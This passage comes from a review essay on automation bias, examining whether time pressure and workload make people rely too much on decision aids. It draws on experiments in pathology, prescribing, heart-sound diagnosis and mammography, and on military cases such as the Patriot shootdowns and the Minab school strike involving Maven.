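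In Johnson's study, when stakes were low, taking one standard deviation longer to decide roughly tripled the odds that someone kept a right answer against wrong advice (odds ratio 3.09). High stakes multiplied that ratio by 0.32, bringing it to about 1, so taking longer made no difference. Johnson's claim that people facing high stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated is therefore stronger than the results support. People also chose how long to take, and may have spent longer on the cases they found hardest.

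It isn't clear how much pressure the participants felt, since both groups rated the diagnoses as about equally important. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will check an aid better just because they have more time and more to lose. If they can't tell whether they or the aid is right, thinking longer may only make them less sure of themselves.

Time pressure can also change how responsible people feel. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 military cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility at 71 with 4 seconds and 73 with 15 seconds, and at 69 with an AI's advice and 75 without it. The researchers reported no effect of time or AI on how often participants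 attacked. They interpret the lower ratings under time pressure as support for the idea that hurry leads to overreliance, but they did not measure how often participants accepted wrong advice, and a two-point drop in felt responsibility is weak evidence that they did so more often.

### Matching faces and writing code

More recent work has moved to tasks where people already use AI. In Hua's (2023) University of Adelaide thesis, *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure*, 56 people viewed pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. They decided whether the faces belonged to the same person, saw a facial recognition system's answer and then gave a final answer. Viewing time had no significant effect on overall accuracy. But with less time, people did worse on pairs of different people, an error that would let an impostor through at a border. Participants often followed the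 system even when it was wrong.

The title of a 2025 paper by Hua and two co-authors gives its conclusion: *Time pressure increases automation reliance in a face matching task*. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists also moved further towards an AI's estimates under time pressure, with an average weight of advice of 0.54, compared with 0.48 without it.

The longest deadlines so far come from Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, who gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. Nobody could score this work by counting accepted and rejected answers, so the researchers recorded each developer's screen and keystrokes, divided the work into steps, and had a language model estimate the steps needed without AI. If *n* is the number of steps recorded and *m* the number needed without AI, then

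offloading score = (*m* − *n*)/*m*

The score is the share of steps saved, so a developer who took 12 steps for a job that would otherwise need 20 would score 8/20, or 0.4. Developers with one hour averaged 0.45, compared with 0.31 for those with four. The one-hour group reused the AI's output directly in 26% of their interactions with it, compared with 12% for the four-hour group, and rejected it less often.

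This is weaker evidence about time pressure than it looks, because Padmakumar and colleagues treated it as established that time pressure increases reliance and used the experiment to check that their score would detect it. If the score had shown no difference, that would have been evidence of a problem with the score rather than with the assumption. More conventional measures, such as the share of the code that came from AI, did not differ significantly. A high score also doesn't mean overreliance, because it is sensible to hand routine work to a good tool when you have only an hour.

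### When a deadline can raise accuracy

The gains in Rice's experiments and the losses in Rieger and Manzey's can both follow from the simple model of reliance used earlier for the engine-monitoring research. With *d* as the share of decisions left to the aid, *r* as the aid's accuracy and *h* as the person's own, it gives

joint accuracy = (1 − *d*)*h* + *dr*

A deadline lowers *h*, a person's accuracy when working alone, and may raise *d*, the share of decisions left to the aid. For example, someone without a deadline might be right 80% of the time when working alone and leave 30% of decisions to the aid. With a deadline, the same person might be right 70% of the time when working alone.

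| Aid right in | Decisions left to the aid when hurried | Joint accuracy, unhurried | Joint accuracy, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 84.5% | 92.5% |
| 95% | 40% | 84.5% | 80% |
| 65% | 90% | 75.5% | 65.5% |

The top and bottom rows reproduce the pattern Rice and colleagues found. In the middle row, the aid is as excellent as in the top row, but time pressure makes the person rely on it only slightly more, and accuracy falls. In this example, a deadline improves accuracy only if it makes the person leave more than 58% of decisions to the aid. A very tight limit might do that, but 4.5 seconds per bag might not. If targets are easy to find, *h* stays high and leaving more decisions to the aid adds little, as the 2013 experiment found.

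The researchers also used different standards of success. In the top row, the hurried pair does better than the unhurried pair, so the deadline seems to help. But the hurried pair still does worse than the aid alone, which is right 95% of the time, so the person seems to be a hindrance. Rieger and Manzey made both comparisons and found no advantage for time pressure in either.

The model assumes that people choose which decisions to delegate without regard to whether the aid is right, so it predicts that a person and an aid together can never beat the better of the two. But Swaroop's hurried participants scored 0.74 when they saw the advice first, slightly above the AI's 0.70 and well above the 0.51 scored by people working alone. They could check a recommendation quickly because the explanation included an intermediate symptom that they could look up in the rules. A screener, by contrast,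 has to search the whole bag to confirm that it is safe.

A more reliable aid is harder for a person to improve on. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gave everyone 9 seconds per bag and varied the aid's reliability. With a simple danger-or-safe alarm, people's ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones exceeded the aid's by about 70% when the aid was right 70% of the time, but by only 11% when it was right 90% of the time. These figures may overstate how much people added, because Zhou excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, which is one of the outcomes the experiment was meant to measure, and the analysis included only 18 others.

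## Military targeting: two experiments, Patriot and Maven

People who choose military targets often have little time and an aid that is usually right. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) gave 18 people a simplified version of the job, in which they had to decide quickly which friendly unit should attack which enemy unit. Sometimes they worked without the aid. At other times it either organised the information or recommended what to do, with recommendations ranging from a ranked list to a single best choice. The aid was right 60% or 80% of the time.

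People chose correctly 89% of the time without the aid, but only 70% of the time when it was wrong. The loss was larger when the aid made specific recommendations and when it was generally reliable. Suppose that people always chose correctly when the aid was right. With an aid of reliability *r*, their accuracy would then be

accuracy = *r* + 0.70(1 − *r*)

This equals the unaided 89% when *r* is about 63%. An aid less reliable than that would lower accuracy even if nobody rejected good advice. The estimate is rough because the loss from wrong advice also depended on how reliable the aid was. But the aid made people faster when it was right, which may justify some errors if a slow decision is also dangerous.

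Everyone in this experiment was under time pressure, so the 19-point drop doesn't show how much of the harm time pressure caused. The same is true of the stall rates in the icing experiment.

### Planning missile strikes with less time

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Yves Boussemart, Mary Cummings and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology varied how much time participants, mostly students, had to assign Tomahawk missiles to missions. They predicted that people would rely more on automation when hurried. Each missile had to have the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. A good plan also covered the most important missions first, used the missiles most likely to hit, and took them from ships due back in port soon.

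Participants could build the plan by hand or ask the software for a complete one. The software's plans always met the requirements for warheads and navigation but were usually not the best possible, as the experimenters explained during training. In one session, participants had five minutes, which earlier trials had shown was comfortable. In the other, new orders reversed the priorities of the missions after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to replan.

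The 16 people in the analysis used the software more in the hurried session, as predicted. The odds of making more calls to it doubled (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42 times). Doubled odds would raise a 50% chance of using the software in the calm session to 67% in the hurried one. Use did not differ significantly during the first three and a half minutes, when the two sessions were alike.

However, the new orders also created more work. Someone who used the software once per plan would have used it once in the calm session and twice in the hurried one, without being more inclined to rely on it. A cleaner test would have changed the orders in both sessions and varied only the time left afterwards.

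The experiment also provides little evidence about overreliance, because the software never proposed an invalid assignment. Plans made under time pressure did not score significantly worse overall. The researchers suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to affect the scores, or that the software may have compensated for it.

Some participants used the software less than they could have. Several said afterwards that they should have turned to it when the orders changed but had felt too rushed to think clearly. Others had refused to use it because they expected to do better by hand, and they seemed to struggle most with the new orders. The best plan made under time pressure came from a participant who got a valid plan from the software, which left him time to improve it by changing the assignment of a pair of missiles.

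### The Tornado and the missing reply

Real crews have also had to decide within about a minute. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard the two planes. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired on the radar, but nobody was hurt.

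The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Britain's Ministry of Defence summarized the board of inquiry's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

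The crew checked the classification by sending an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. The wrong classification and the misleading lack of a reply each made the other more believable.

| Contributing factor | Where the fault lay | How it affected the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Very broad criteria for classifying a missile | Software settings | The screen showed a descending aircraft as a missile |
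| No reply from the Tornado's transponder | Aircraft | The crew's main check supported the wrong classification |
| No codes loaded for the backup query | Battery's preparation | The crew had no second electronic check |
| Communications equipment still in transit | Deployment | The crew lacked a full picture of nearby air traffic |
| Weak safeguards on firing in self-defence | Rules of engagement | The crew could fire on a false classification |
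| Training to fire early and trust the system | Training | The crew had little reason to wait |

Only the last of these is mainly about the crew's willingness to check. A more suspicious crew could have waited, or radioed a neighbouring battery that had better links to headquarters. The board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would have been a useful check. But if the symbol had been right, the crew could have been killed while they waited.

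The crew's training made that choice harder to get right. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the particular threats they were likely to face in Iraq. Someone who has never seen the system misclassify an aircraft cannot judge how much a few more seconds of watching might reveal. The Berlin students who had only been told that their aid could fail were in a similar position until it failed.

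Overreliance under time pressure therefore does not fully explain the shootdown. The crew accepted a wrong classification and had very little time, but more time would have helped only if they had used it to wait or to call someone, and doctrine called for neither.

### An automatic launch, and why rare errors mattered

Time pressure explains even less about the second shootdown. On 2 April, a Patriot battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, recounts that the battalion headquarters ordered the battery to ready its launchers. The battery was set to fire automatically, so readying the launchers started an engagement that nobody had meant to order. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

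The immediate mistake was misjudging what the machine would do in its current setting. No one at the controls accepted a recommendation to fire, and a thorough check of the missile track might not have corrected the mistake.

In its 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights and some 60 Patriot batteries. That created potentially millions of occasions for a battery to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

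Multiplying 41,000 flights by 60 batteries gives a rough total of 2.5 million possible encounters. If the system mistook an aircraft for a missile once in a million encounters, it would make two or three such errors. Patriot crews engaged nine real missiles, so even at that error rate, about a fifth of apparent missiles would be friendly aircraft. Most aircraft never came near most batteries, so the true error rate per encounter must have been higher. The estimated proportion is still close to the actual one, since two of the 11 engagements by US batteries hit friendly aircraft.

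Crews trained to trust the system had presumably learned that it was almost always right. That could be so across all the objects it tracked, even if it was right much less often about those it labelled as missiles. A reliability figure is useful to an operator only if it applies to the kind of output in front of them, and that figure changes with the number of friendly aircraft in the sky.

The board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, which suited a defence against heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control.

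### What the Army's analysis added

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the human factors in the shootdowns for the Army and later summarised the work in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He concluded that the Army had automated much of the crew's job without working out what the crew should then do, and had not trained people well enough to supervise the automated system. Training consisted largely of drills, which teach a crew to carry out an engagement quickly but not to judge whether it makes sense. Tests had revealed the misclassification problem long before the war.

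The general in charge of the Army's air defence school described the job as a day of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Patriot is hard to fit into a simple theory of workload because the crew had too little to do for most of a shift, the problem Bainbridge described, and then suddenly had too little time. In that minute, an operator who had not been actively following the air traffic would have to start from the symbol, without prior knowledge of the traffic to compare it with.

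Hawley's account makes this explanation plausible, but nobody tested the same crews on the same false track after a busy hour and after a quiet one, or with two minutes to respond instead of one. The inquiries provide much stronger evidence about what went wrong with the equipment and rules than about how workload affected the crew's attention.

### Maven and the school in Minab

A Patriot crew judges one approaching object at a time, but in the 2026 Iran war the difficulty was the number of targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. US forces used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources, suggests and ranks targets, and helps plan attacks.

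On the first day, 28 February, two US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. US databases still listed the site as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, although by 2017 walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base next door.

The strongest press evidence of overreliance is a Bloomberg investigation, which Torpey (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had depended too much on Maven. Staff had entered the school's site along with other candidate targets, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the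 intelligence, though it isn't clear why. If this account is right, they made an omission error when no warning came.

The same officials also said time was short. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and the pace of the opening attack left less time for extra confirmation.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding weaknesses in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with the officials' account, because software can work as designed while its users rely on it for a check it does not make.

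After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. The features may also make it more tempting to still accept records without checking them, because users now have some reason to think an unflagged record has passed a check.

### Competing accounts of the mistake

Earlier, in March, US officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. In another earlier report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The base would probably have been on a list of fixed targets that the United States had compiled over decades, whereas the military mainly used AI to find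 unknown or moving targets.

The list could have been corrected earlier. Torpey reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that also blamed the missed note and the separate systems. A reviewer who opened the targeting record would not have found the note, even with more time.

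*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) describes a July CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence. They said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify the intelligence again. On this account, officials relied too little on correct warnings, whereas Bloomberg's sources described users who expected a warning that the software was not designed to give.

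Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in a system the users were not looking at, or if the people who saw the alerts were not the people who approved the strike. Adding warnings could help users who had none, but officials who chose to ignore warnings for lack of time would need more time, more staff or a rule that stopped them from going ahead.

The Pentagon had not released the results of its investigation by 26 November 2026, O'Connor reports, although officials had told Bloomberg by September that the report had been nearly complete for months. Experts commissioned by the UN's main human rights body have published their findings. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that they found "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike on the school was a war crime, and concluded that the United States had not done everything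 feasible to verify the target. That conclusion concerns what the military had a duty to check, and does not establish whether the reviewers failed to do so because they were overloaded.

### What would show that load was a cause

The figure of 1,000 targets in a day sounds like overwhelming work, but it counts strikes, not reviews. Albergotti writes that human reviewers would normally have looked over fixed targets in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack, and analysts had years before that to examine many of the sites. To estimate the load, we need to know how many people shared the work:

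minutes per target = (reviewers × minutes each worked) / (targets × reviews per target)

None of the press accounts gives the number of reviewers or how long they spent on each target. If 1,000 targets each needed one review in the last 48 hours, and each reviewer worked two 12-hour shifts (1,440 minutes), ten reviewers would have had about 14 minutes per target. A hundred reviewers would have had nearly two and a half hours. These times would halve if each target needed two reviews.

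The workload appears to have grown while the staff shrank. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that officials added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack. Torpey reports that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had fallen from ten people to one. If the team's job had been to review all 1,000 targets, that cut would have raised the load from 100 targets per person to 1,000. Nobody from any of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched, which is better evidence that a check was missing than that it was rushed.

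Investigators would also need the rejection rate, the share of proposed targets that reviewers turned down. A fall from 5% to 1% as the pace increased could mean that reviewers checked less carefully, that the proposals improved, or that earlier reviewers had already removed the bad ones. To tell these apart, a separate team with plenty of time could review a random sample of approved targets from busy and quiet periods. If load had weakened the checking, the team should find more mistakes among the targets approved in busy periods.

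Such a review would have to be large. If one approved target in 100 were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain no mistakes more than a third of the time, and investigators would need a sample of about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without those checks, the military can't know how often its reviewers approve bad targets, whatever pace they work at.

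Even if load clearly affected reviews across all targets, that would not prove it caused the strike on the school. The record had been wrong for about nine years, including long periods without a deadline. More time would not have revealed a note in an unconnected system. But the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so a reviewer with time for a quick search could have found it. Whether load mattered in Minab therefore depends on whether reviewers normally searched this way and whether they stopped when the target list grew.

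## Clinicians with decision support under load

Researchers can show clinicians comparable cases with and without a time limit and compare their answers with the correct ones, whereas nobody can rerun a targeting decision with more time. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, ran such a comparison with 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. *Stuck on Suggestions* analyses the same experiment in more depth, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

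### Estimating tumour cells in ten seconds

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If there are too few, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting the cells would take too long, so pathologists judge by eye, and they often disagree. Tumour cells can be much larger than the cells around them, which makes it easy to confuse the share of the area they cover with their share of the cells.

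Each participant estimated the percentage in 20 images without help. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate. In both rounds, half the images had a ten-second countdown and the rest had no time limit. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on many of the others.

| Average error, in percentage points | No timer | Ten-second timer |
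|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The AI made estimates more accurate overall. The timer made people less accurate when they worked alone, though the evidence for that is borderline, and it made little difference when they had the AI. On average, people were more accurate with the AI's estimate and ten seconds than with unlimited time and no AI. But everyone used the AI in the second round, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

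The researchers measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The score matches the usual measure whenever the final estimate falls between the first estimate and the advice. The average score was 0.48 without the timer and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The 2024 paper gives 0.49 and 0.55.

This measure can count ordinary inconsistency as reliance, because it ignores the direction in which people move and the first and final estimates were two weeks apart. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, then ignores advice of 60% and estimates the image afresh. A new estimate of 45% scores 0.25 and one of 35% scores 0.17, an average of 0.21. If hurry makes the pathologist less consistent, so that the new estimate is 50% or 30%, the average rises to 0.38, even though the advice still has no influence.

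Hurried estimates were less accurate and probably less consistent, so inconsistency may explain part of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54. The researchers also fitted a model that treats the final estimate as a weighted combination of the person's first estimate and the AI's. With the timer, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight on the person's fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This model accounts for direction, which makes a real increase in reliance more likely. But a more erratic first estimate would also predict the final one less well, so the model doesn't fully rule out inconsistency as an explanation.

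### Whether hurry led to more wrong answers

The researchers used a cutoff of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing, to separate good reliance from bad. They counted an estimate as right if it was on the same side of the cutoff as the true figure. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (about 7%), someone who had been right without help gave a wrong answer that agreed with the AI's. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the timer and 19 without it.

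Time pressure did not make people adopt wrong advice more often, although with so few cases the study could have missed a moderate increase. When people did adopt wrong advice, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the timer and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made overreliance more severe but not more frequent.

The evidence for greater severity is weak. The errors varied widely: their standard deviation was 21 points with the timer and 17 without. If we treat the 38 cases as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point difference runs from roughly −4 to 21, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

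The 7% figure also understates how common overreliance was, because it is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right. In another 29 cases, people who were wrong without help switched to a correct answer that agreed with the AI's. People who crossed the cutoff to agree with the AI were therefore wrong more often than right, even though the AI reduced their average error. For the patient, whether an estimate falls on the right side of the cutoff may matter more than whether it is a few points closer to the true figure.

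People gave good advice more weight than bad. The weight on the AI's advice was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. These figures probably exaggerate how well people could tell good advice from bad, because someone who ignored the AI but happened to make a better second estimate would also have moved towards good advice.

### Experience and confidence

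More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Across four bands of experience, from under five years to more than 15, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up, so the lowest and highest bands differed by about 0.18, three times the effect of the timer. But 15 of the 28 participants were in the highest band and only two were in the lowest.

People who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point scale. Those who were more confident in their estimates with the AI relied on it more, by 0.08 per point. They rated that confidence after seeing the advice, so agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident, rather than confidence leading them to rely on it.

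A hospital can't tell from these results whether experience protects people when they are hurried, because the analysis of experience and confidence left out the timer. The timer was also artificial. The researchers point out that pathologists are usually under pressure from the number of samples they have to get through, not from a countdown on each one. They can hurry through an easy sample to save time for a hard one.

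### Prescribing three medicines or eight

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) varied the amount of work instead of the time available. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for simulated patients, with no time limit. One medicine on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient, and the students were supposed to leave it out. Some lists had three medicines, while others had eight and came with more symptoms, allergies and test results to consider.

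For some patients, the software correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. For others, it missed the danger and warned about a safe medicine instead, and for the rest it gave no warnings. Students could look up any medicine in a built-in reference. The experimenters told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should trust the reference if the two conflicted.

| Alerts | Medicines on the list | Students who prescribed the dangerous medicine | Students who left out the safe medicine |
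|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 46% | 3% |
| None | 8 | 48% | 13% |
| Correct | 3 | 8% | 4% |
| Correct | 8 | 9% | 10% |
| Incorrect | 3 | 79% | 69% |
| Incorrect | 8 | 75% | 64% |

Incorrect alerts caused many errors whether the list had three medicines or eight. Omission and commission errors were slightly less common with eight, but the differences could be due to chance. In another set of three-medicine cases, the experimenters interrupted students while they read the reference and made them calculate a dose. The interruptions made no significant difference either.

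There is no evidence here that extra work increased overreliance, but the increase in work may have been too small to have an effect. Students found the longer lists more demanding, but without alerts they missed the danger about as often with the shorter lists as with the longer ones. They also had no competing tasks, unlike a junior doctor on a ward.

With eight medicines, a correct alert cut the share of medical students who missed the danger by 39 percentage points. When the software failed to give an alert, the share rose by 27 points. If those effects stayed the same, the software would reduce missed dangers overall as long as it caught more than about 40% of them. This break-even point is much lower than the figure of around 80% for the students in the flight simulation and the pilots in icing, because the medical students missed nearly half the dangers on their own and so had more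 to gain from help. The calculation leaves out the harm from false alerts, which led most students to withhold a medicine the patient needed.

### Why students who missed errors had a lower load

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) examined how the same students had used the reference. When students opened it, they spent 34% of their time reading it if they had no alerts, 18% if the alerts were correct and 27% if the alerts were incorrect. Students who made omission or commission errors with incorrect alerts had spent less of their time reading it than those who avoided these errors.

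The longer lists also reduced the share of time students spent reading, from 34% to 20%. The median time to finish was 2 minutes 45 seconds for three medicines and 5 minutes 25 seconds for eight. This implies about 55 seconds of reading for the short list (roughly 18 per medicine) and 63 for the long one (roughly 8 per medicine). These estimates are rough because they combine averages with medians, but they suggest that students did about the same amount of checking in total for both lists, and so less per medicine on the longer one.

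Puzzlingly, less checking didn't lead to more errors. Students were about as likely to open the reference for the medicine that mattered with either list, which may be why errors didn't differ. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that even the short lists may have been complex enough to cause overreliance. Checking also didn't guarantee a right answer, since 46% of the students who opened the reference that contradicted a false alert still followed the alert.

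The three researchers had already tested in 2018 whether overload explained the errors. Students who missed the dangerous medicine had a significantly lower cognitive load than those who caught it, whereas their load should have been higher if overload explained the errors. Students who followed false alerts had about the same load as those who didn't.

The most likely explanation is that the students who missed errors were putting in less effort. Load depends on how hard people work as well as on the task. Comparing eight medicines with a patient's history takes much more thought than moving on because no alert appeared. The students' low load may therefore have been a result of not checking, rather than a cause of it.

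Heavy demands can still reduce checking, even if students who report a higher load check more. In an invented example, one student checks six of eight medicines and rates the load at 8 out of 10, while another checks two and rates it at 3. If both then have to answer a pager while they prescribe, the first might check four medicines and the second none.

Comparing people by their reported workload can therefore lead to wrong predictions about what would happen if an employer gave them more work. Dorneich's pilots showed the opposite pattern, accepting the aid's inferior plan when they reported high workload, but that comparison has the same weakness.

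### A heart-sound aid that stopped working

The medical students could look up the right answer, but a doctor listening to a heart often has only their own judgement to check an AI's against. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice when an AI that assesses heart sounds malfunctioned. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

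Participants read beforehand that the AI had been right 96% of the time in earlier tests. In the experiment, it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the experimenters also showed a visual trace from a different recording, so that it didn't match the sound.

Participants worked in a quiet room with headphones, had no other tasks and could replay each sound as often as they liked. The experimenters did not vary load, so the trial shows how well people oversee an AI under fairly good conditions.

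Even so, their accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten and there were only two possible answers, so they must have given the same wrong answer as the AI 42% of the time. They also rejected some correct advice on the first ten, where they would have scored 90% by accepting everything.

Only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable when asked about the experiment in general, and only 18 did when asked directly whether the system had changed. The decline should have been conspicuous. If a person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *r* and their mistakes are unrelated, then

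share of cases in which they disagree = *h*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *h*)*r*

Someone who is right 80% of the time would disagree with the AI on about 26% of sounds if the AI were right 90% of the time, and on 80% if the AI were always wrong. In this trial, that person would disagree with the AI on two or three of the first ten sounds and eight of the last ten.

But a disagreement with the AI doesn't show who is wrong, and many participants seem to have doubted themselves. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their confidence in these first answers fell during the session, sooner than their trust in the AI did, even though the answers did not become less accurate.

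A doctor who can't tell whether the AI is wrong or they misheard won't necessarily catch more of the AI's mistakes by having less to do. This task is very different from engine monitoring, where a shifted pointer showed that something was wrong and people with no other work detected nearly all of the software's failures. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, time pressure and competing demands to make oversight even harder, but they did not test this.

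On the last ten sounds, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer ended up with 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Scores varied so much that this gap alone could be due to chance, so the trial is better evidence that answering first did not help than that it did harm.

In Swaroop's logic puzzles, by contrast, people who answered first followed fewer poor recommendations, and advice given after the inspection protected luggage screeners from the effects of a deadline. The results may differ because people solving puzzles could check a recommendation against the rules. Someone who had already listened to a heart sound could only replay it and decide whether to trust their own judgment over a system with a reported accuracy of 96%.

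The AI always deteriorated in the same order, so tiredness might have contributed to the falling scores. Tiredness is unlikely to be the main reason, because people's accuracy before they saw the advice stayed stable.

Recording doctors' first answers could help a hospital even if it doesn't help the individual doctor. If a department's disagreement rate jumped from 26% to 80%, the hospital would notice within a few dozen cases just by counting disagreements. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better able to detect malfunctions than physicians treating patients under time pressure.

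### Unmarked cancers on mammograms

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer face the same difficulty, since they may not learn for a year or more that they missed a tumour. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output*, examined software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. The study followed a British clinical trial in which the software made no overall difference to detection. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report: CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, a later analysis of the trial found that the software helped in some cases and did harm in others, depending on the reader's ability and the difficulty of the case.

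Alberdi and colleagues found that readers using the software missed more of the cancers it had failed to mark than readers working without it. These are omission errors, like those of the students who prescribed a dangerous medicine because no alert appeared. *The message matters* reports the same pattern in later research. Compared with reading without the software, readers missed fewer cancers when it marked them correctly and more when it marked nothing or the wrong area.

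An AI's overall rating can also mislead radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Experience gave them some protection, as it may have for the pathologists, but they still misjudged most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

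These studies compare readers with and without marks, or with right and wrong suggestions. They don't show whether a radiologist with a long list of patients is more likely to miss an unmarked cancer than one with a short list.

### Using AI to decide who reads what

A Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women divided the work differently and had much better results. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, software first gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist then read most of the examinations, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could see the scores and the software's marks on suspicious areas.

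Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group, compared with 73.8% in the group with two radiologists and no AI, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance.

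Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work (ecancer, 2026). Reading each woman's examination twice takes 200 readings per 100 women, so a 44% cut leaves about 112, which means only about one examination in eight would have had a second reader.

With the older software in Britain, readers still had to search every mammogram and also consider the software's marks. If they searched less carefully where there was no mark, they saved effort in the places where the software might have missed something. In Sweden, the software mainly directed the second reader to the examinations most likely to show cancer. A radiologist still read every mammogram, including those with low scores.

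Overreliance was still possible under this arrangement. A radiologist who saw a low score might have looked less closely, with no second reader to catch a missed cancer. But many cancers missed this way would have been found before the next screening, and cancers found between screenings did not become more common. If low scores did make radiologists less careful, other benefits of the system seem to have made up for it.

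The division of work may not be the main reason for the better results, because the Swedish software was also about two decades newer and probably much more accurate. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to show the software's marks to two readers in one group and use the same software's scores to assign readers in the other.

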